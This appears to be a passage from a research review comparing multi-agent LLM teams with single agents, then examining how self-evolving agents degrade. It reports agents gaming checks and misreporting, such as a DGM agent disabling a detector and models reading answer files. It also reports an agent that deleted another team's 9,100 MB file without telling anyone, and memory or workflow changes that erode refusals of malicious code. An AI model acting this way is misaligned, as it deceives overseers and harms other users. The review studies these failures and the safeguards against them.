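The inequality describes an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams catch up as a single agent uses its context less effectively. The inequality also assumes that everything in the messages comes from a context the single agent has. It therefore doesn't cover sub-agents that bring in new information by searching different websites. That may be why teams do better on financial research than on puzzles.

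Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, without search. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens (tokens a model uses to reason before it answers). With only 100 tokens, the teams were often ahead, but neither they nor the single agent could reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, and debate, the closest team, averaged 38.0%.

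Tran and Kiela's rule for ties is generous, since it treats any two systems with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in two of the team designs on one dataset. They suspect that the budget control explains this gap. In a single call, Gemini's visible reasoning stopped well short of its allowance, so a team that makes several calls does more reasoning on the same nominal budget.

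Gao, Li and colleagues found the same loss of information in real logs. In one maths debate, a solver reached the correct answer, 55, but the summariser reported only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver changed its answer to 28. In a programming team, a reviewer listed so many unlikely edge cases that the programmer's code got worse.

### One agent playing every role

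Since the agents in automatically designed teams usually share one model, they may not need to be separate. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by running each workflow in two ways, using workflows found by AFlow and by its own search method, OneFlow. The usual way is to make a separate call for each agent. The other is to keep a single conversation, in which the program adds each role prompt as a new message and the same model plays every role in turn.

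They also prove that the two give the same results if the tools behave predictably, the model chooses its words in the same way, and each agent sees the same history. In practice the last condition often fails, because a separate agent usually sees only part of the history. The scores, averaged over three runs with GPT-4o-mini, help show whether that matters.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
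|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 73.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 50.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 71.2 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Cost of all six | not reported | $6.28 | $4.09 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

With OneFlow's workflows, a single agent matched the team on every benchmark. With AFlow's workflows, it trailed the team on four of the six benchmarks, by up to 3.7 points on HotpotQA. The single agent and the team both mostly beat chain-of-thought prompting, so the steps in the workflow help. Giving each step to a separate agent adds little or nothing. The search is still necessary, because the single agent follows a workflow that the search found.

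One agent is cheaper because a model can reuse its earlier computation on text that stays in the same conversation. However, the dollar savings are calculated assuming this reuse works perfectly. Measured running time on Qwen3-8B, an open model, barely changed. It was 53.5 seconds against 55.0 with AFlow's workflow, and 4.8 against 4.3 with OneFlow's.

These tests used small, older models on short tasks. A single conversation also can't run steps in parallel, and it gets cluttered on long tasks, so the result doesn't carry over to an orchestrator that sends ten agents to search the web.

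### Where teams still win

Teams did better than a single agent with a comparable budget in two tests on longer tasks. *EvoMAS* generates a team and improves it with feedback from its runs. Its test used SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Tokens (millions) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Majority vote | 11.7 | 30.3 |
| One agent, restarted until the budget ran out | 29 | 33.6 |
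| One agent, best of 10 runs | 40 | 37.8 |
| *EvoMAS* | 29 | 42.7 |

Ten attempts gained only 4.2 points, far less than the gain calculated for independent attempts. Either the agent kept failing the same tasks, or the LLM judge often failed to pick the best run. The team beat ten attempts with fewer tokens, which is the kind of result to look for in a fair test. However, the result came from the system's own developers, and the team used about 13 times the tokens of a single run for 9 more points.

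Wu and colleagues ran the other test on BrowseComp, using the same model in every role and the same budget limit with and without sub-agents. With sub-agents, Qwen3.8-Max rose from 63.2% to 72.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 67.4% to 75.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 65.2% to 71.2%. On a benchmark this large, gains of 6 to 9 points are well beyond chance. Ling-3-Flash, the smallest of the four models, scored a point lower with sub-agents until it was trained to delegate.

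Teamwork may not explain all of these gains. Another model call checks every sub-agent's report before the orchestrator sees it. The single agents may also have suffered from crowded contexts, which accounted for much of Kimi K2.5's apparent swarm advantage on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues didn't give the single agent repeated attempts.

Changing a benchmark can also make teams win. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a generated workflow scored 40.5% on questions about long documents, while a single agent with the same small model and budget scored 48.0%. On a set of financial documents, the workflow scored 33.0% and the single agent 38.0%. The researchers then used their own method to make the long-document questions harder, and the workflow scored 51.6% to the single agent's 12.3%. But the workflow's score rose by 11 points on these supposedly harder questions,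 so they seem to suit a workflow. The result gives little indication of how often such questions come up.

### Whether better models close the gap

Gao, Li and colleagues compared the gains that three teams originally reported with ChatGPT against the gains they measured themselves with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Team and test | ChatGPT, alone → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone → team | Share of the single agent's errors removed |
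|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 93.2 | 63%, then 31% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2 → 68.2 | 79.6 → 80.8 | 33%, then 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77 → 85 | 93.8 → 94.6 | 35%, then 13% |

The last column is the better guide because a single agent that already scores 90% leaves less room for improvement. The values in that column also fell by half or more, so limited room doesn't fully explain the teams' smaller advantage. Some of the fall may reflect the difference between developers' own results and an outside rerun. Teams still consistently beat the single agent on AIME, the hardest maths set.

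On BrowseComp, by contrast, the three strongest models gained most from sub-agents. They solved over 60% of the questions alone, well above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expect extra agents to hurt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a restarted single agent solved 71.4% of the tasks, and *EvoMAS* beat it by 7.7 points. The lead was 9.1 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so on this benchmark a much better model reduced the advantage only slightly.

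The length of the work probably explains most of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues allowed about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which leaves very few for each agent when a team divides them. The BrowseComp teams used between 277,000 and 402,000 tokens per question, more than fits comfortably in one context. Better models seem to remove the need for teams on tasks that fit in a single context, such as short programs and school maths. They also get better at delegating longer work that splits into independent parts.

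According to Tran and Kiela, *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke et al., 2026), a study of learned orchestration, also found that the benefit depends on the structure of the task and on how results are verified. Gao, Li and colleagues suggest having a single agent try first and a team take over the requests that need it. They report accuracy gains of 1.1% to 12%. The cost saving is less clear, because they report a maximum of 20% in the abstract and 88.1% in the introduction.

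### Very large teams in use

Companies have run teams far larger than any in these tests. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early example. Tran and Kiela cite it for the argument that much of a team's apparent advantage comes from extra computation, while Kim and colleagues cite it for a 15-fold increase in tokens, without giving the baseline. In a later Anthropic project, sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel to build a C compiler. Zhang treats such company figures as reports of scale, not as independently verified evidence about how well the agents coordinate.

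The most striking results are in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Computers checked both proofs, so the teams clearly produced something valuable.

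The number of agents doesn't show whether an orchestrator created them as needs arose or a person launched them all at the start. It also doesn't show how the team compares with a single agent, and giving one agent the same amount of work would be impractical. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about 100 years. A more useful baseline would be 10,000 agents that use the same total tokens but don't communicate. That baseline could be strong in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out a successful attempt automatically. It would probably be weaker for the Fermat proof, which involved translating a long, known argument into checkable form. The parts of that translation have to fit together, and most of them can be written in parallel.

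## How self-changing systems get worse

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a system that learns from its results has few ways to go wrong. Most self-changing systems learn from a weaker measure, such as the share of tests passed or a score from an LLM judge, and keep any change that raises it, even an unwanted one. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of features of the disease.

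An agent can raise its score without doing the task, as a DGM agent did when it disabled the detector for invented tool calls. An agent can also get better at the task while losing something the score doesn't measure, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen in an agent's memory. If the system ranks stored lessons by task success, a rule such as "ask before deleting files" will rank below shortcuts, because the rule rarely helps finish a task. Once the system drops the rule, later versions have no record that it existed.

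### The misevolution study

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". They tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. For three of these four kinds of change, they measured safety before and after, then tried a simple remedy. The figures are percentages.

| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
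|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Wrote malicious code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Wrote malicious code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

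In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. The 4.5-point fall in the table is only 18 of 400 requests, but all four Absolute-Zero models scored lower on every safety test after training. On the largest test, with about 21,300 requests, their scores fell by between 5.7 and 9.4 points, far more than chance would produce. The two coding models refused about a third of requests for malicious code before training, but only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. Safety fell gradually over the 200 training steps that Shao and colleagues tracked, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

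SEAgent operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its recent failures. Its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% with this training. It initially refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but did so after training.

SE-Agent records strategies from its past runs and leaves its weights unchanged. It refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code at first, and 87 after three rounds of fixing software bugs. In that later test, it wrote the code in 33 cases and neither refused nor succeeded in the other 40.

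Another memory test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and user ratings. In one case, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. The test shows how strongly a misleading memory can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how often agents would build one, because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves. A simulated customer-service agent did build one. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Then its behaviour suddenly got much worse.

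The tool tests used 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, it might write a tool to unpack an archive, then use it on an archive containing a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", which is higher than any figure in its table. The tests had no "before" measurement and no comparison with agents that wrote a fresh tool each time, so they can't show how much of the risk came from reuse.

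Six models also had to turn software projects from the internet into tools, with malicious code hidden in 371 samples. The best model refused only 7.28% of these samples. This is a serious weakness, but an agent would have it before any evolution.

AFlow's workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose one. The choosing step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful. Refusals can also become rarer simply because the model gets more tries. If each try had an independent 36.3% chance of refusal, the model would refuse on all three 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Tries at the same request are probably not independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how a search for better code can weaken refusals without changing the model.

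None of the remedies restored the original level of safety. A short round of safety training recovered most of the loss in Absolute-Zero. Telling agents to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently recovered less than a third of the refusals lost through memory, and adding a safety instruction to AFlow's choosing step also recovered less than a third of its lost refusals. The largest gain came from telling agents to check outside projects for safety before packaging them, which raised refusals of malicious samples from 7.28% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% with another.

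### Later evidence for and against

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest confirmation that memory can make agents less safe in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models learn only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

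They also ruled out the longer prompt as the cause. In a second experiment, in which the memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o reached 51% with its stored lessons but only 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that removing the evolved memory substantially reduced unsafe responses.

Some of the rise in unsafe outcomes reflects agents becoming more capable more than becoming less cautious. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a lesson turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases on household tasks, the lesson had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. An agent that is safe because it fails at tasks will look less safe as it improves, even if its judgement doesn't get worse. Most of the remaining cases came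 from lessons on how to complete tasks, which gave no advice on when to stop. Storing examples of refusals limited the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Reward hacking (raising the measured score without the intended improvement) can also become less common as a system changes itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on hidden data. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% on a family of tasks that was not used to select rewrites. An agent that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

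Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop never optimised for less reward hacking. But selecting on hidden data probably discouraged it indirectly, because a rewrite that games the visible score gains nothing on hidden data. They didn't test this by running a version that selected on visible scores. The result doesn't contradict Shao and colleagues, because hidden task scores don't measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests.

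### When a successful log records cheating

Methods that learn from logs usually treat a high score as a sign of good work, an assumption that fails when an agent cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

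Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan reports cheating as a share of all runs, but for a system that learns from its successes, the relevant figure is the share of successful runs that involved cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer file. They passed without cheating in only 26.1% of all attempts.

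Keeping only successful runs can increase the proportion that involve cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 runs out of 100, always passing when it does, and solves 40% of the other 90 honestly. Of the 46 runs that pass, 22% are cheats. Fine-tuning on successful logs, as SiriuS does, would train the model on those cheats. This is an inference from the cheating rates, since none of these measurements involved training on the logs.

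Related experiments make the inference plausible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to pursue harmful goals in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a possible remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for cheating. A model trained on examples of cheating with these prompts does not learn to cheat. If that works for logs too, a developer could relabel detected cheats instead of discarding them, but undetected ones would still do harm.

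Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied memory instead of training. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games, and the answer was hidden in a file they could find. Once a model had read the file, it almost always read it again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but part of the pattern may arise because some models cheat more than others, and a model that has cheated once is more likely to be one of them.

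A large share of apparent gains can also be illusory. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents repeatedly optimised programs against visible tests. 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another raised the visible score without a gain on the real tasks. A system that stored each apparent improvement as a lesson would mostly be storing noise on the first benchmark.

### Finding the fault in a team's log

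Logs of failed runs are useful only if something can identify what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of this ability. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed runs by agent teams. Captain Agent's automatically built teams produced 126 of them, and Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced the rest. Human experts agreed on which agent made the decisive error and at which step.

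*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that LLMs were close to random at finding the step that caused a failure in the original tests. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives more recent figures for a model that simply reads the log and identifies the agent and step responsible. On the 58 hand-designed logs, it found the right agent 53.45% of the time and the right step 18.97% of the time. On the generated logs, it found the right agent 42.06% of the time and the right step 29.35% of the time. A method that models how an error spreads from step to step had the best step accuracy on both sets, but every method compared was much worse at finding the step than the agent.

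*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* disputes the pessimistic reading and blames the labels, because Who&When accepts only one answer and a failure can have several reasonable causes. In the Einstein run, one could blame the researcher for leaving out the doctorate or the instruction to report in one line. The objection is fair, and the single-answer labels probably explain some of the low scores. *ReCast* (2026) uses a successor, Who&When Pro, with firmer labels. Its creators inserted known errors into successful runs and kept a log only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 logs. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though.

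*MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error message, and that LLM judges disagree about the cause. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorted such failures into 14 kinds, using logs from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the total as 1,642 logs and names the three groups in the table below. The table's examples come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same scheme to its own logs.

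| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores the task's instructions or acts outside its role |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague, drifts off the task or doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Task verification | The team stops too early or approves a wrong result |

The Einstein team's mistake falls in the middle group. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the 2025 study's conclusion that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because some come from how the team is organised.

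Every method that learns from particular mistakes is limited by how accurately it can find them. If a system identifies the decisive step only 19% of the time, about four in five of its lessons would concern the wrong step. Some of these might still help, but others would make agents avoid harmless actions. OPOD's hints and LEAD-RL's labels for individual reports depend on the same kind of judgement. Testing the correction, as Liu and colleagues' sleep-time method does, is safer than trusting the diagnosis, but it requires a copy of the environment.

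### Safeguards and their effect

Shao and colleagues' checklist for deploying self-evolving agents includes a fixed set of safety tests before each update, a log of every self-modification, a tested way to roll back to a safe version, and human approval for high-stakes actions. They did not test these measures, so evidence for them has to come from other systems.

EvoGuard's results support checking updates before keeping them. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored much lower without its archive, which supports keeping old versions to return to. The archive also let the search explore several lines at once, so rollback explains only part of the difference. Human reviewers caught the Darwin Gödel Machine tampering with its detector. Such review is easier when changes are text. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found reward hacking in agents that learned through written memory, and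 notes that people can inspect such a memory and intervene.

The EvoGuard and archive results measure task performance, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. The AFlow workflow that had almost stopped refusing to write malicious code would have passed a regression test made only of coding problems. The fixed set also needs harmful requests, as well as harmless ones to catch an agent that refuses too much.

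Rollback also works only if someone notices the damage. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit a tampered component, so faults can build up. Undoing a bad lesson also means deleting the logs of the runs it misled.

Several measures aim at cheating directly:

- **Instructions.** In Kouremetis's tests, explicit prohibitions and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still produced cheated passes, and the prompt increased cheating in four.
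- **Isolation.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test by reading stored answers. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.
- **Audits during training.** The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) closed loopholes in their training tasks and gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero. Detected cheating stayed below 2% of logs throughout, though a detector can't count what it misses.

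An impossible task is also an easy way to catch cheating. The contract-analysis test happened to contain a case that no honest agent could pass, and the cheating runs passed it. After its earlier audits failed to reveal severe misalignment in a model, Anthropic added a hacking challenge designed to have no legitimate solution to its pre-release checks. The company expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.
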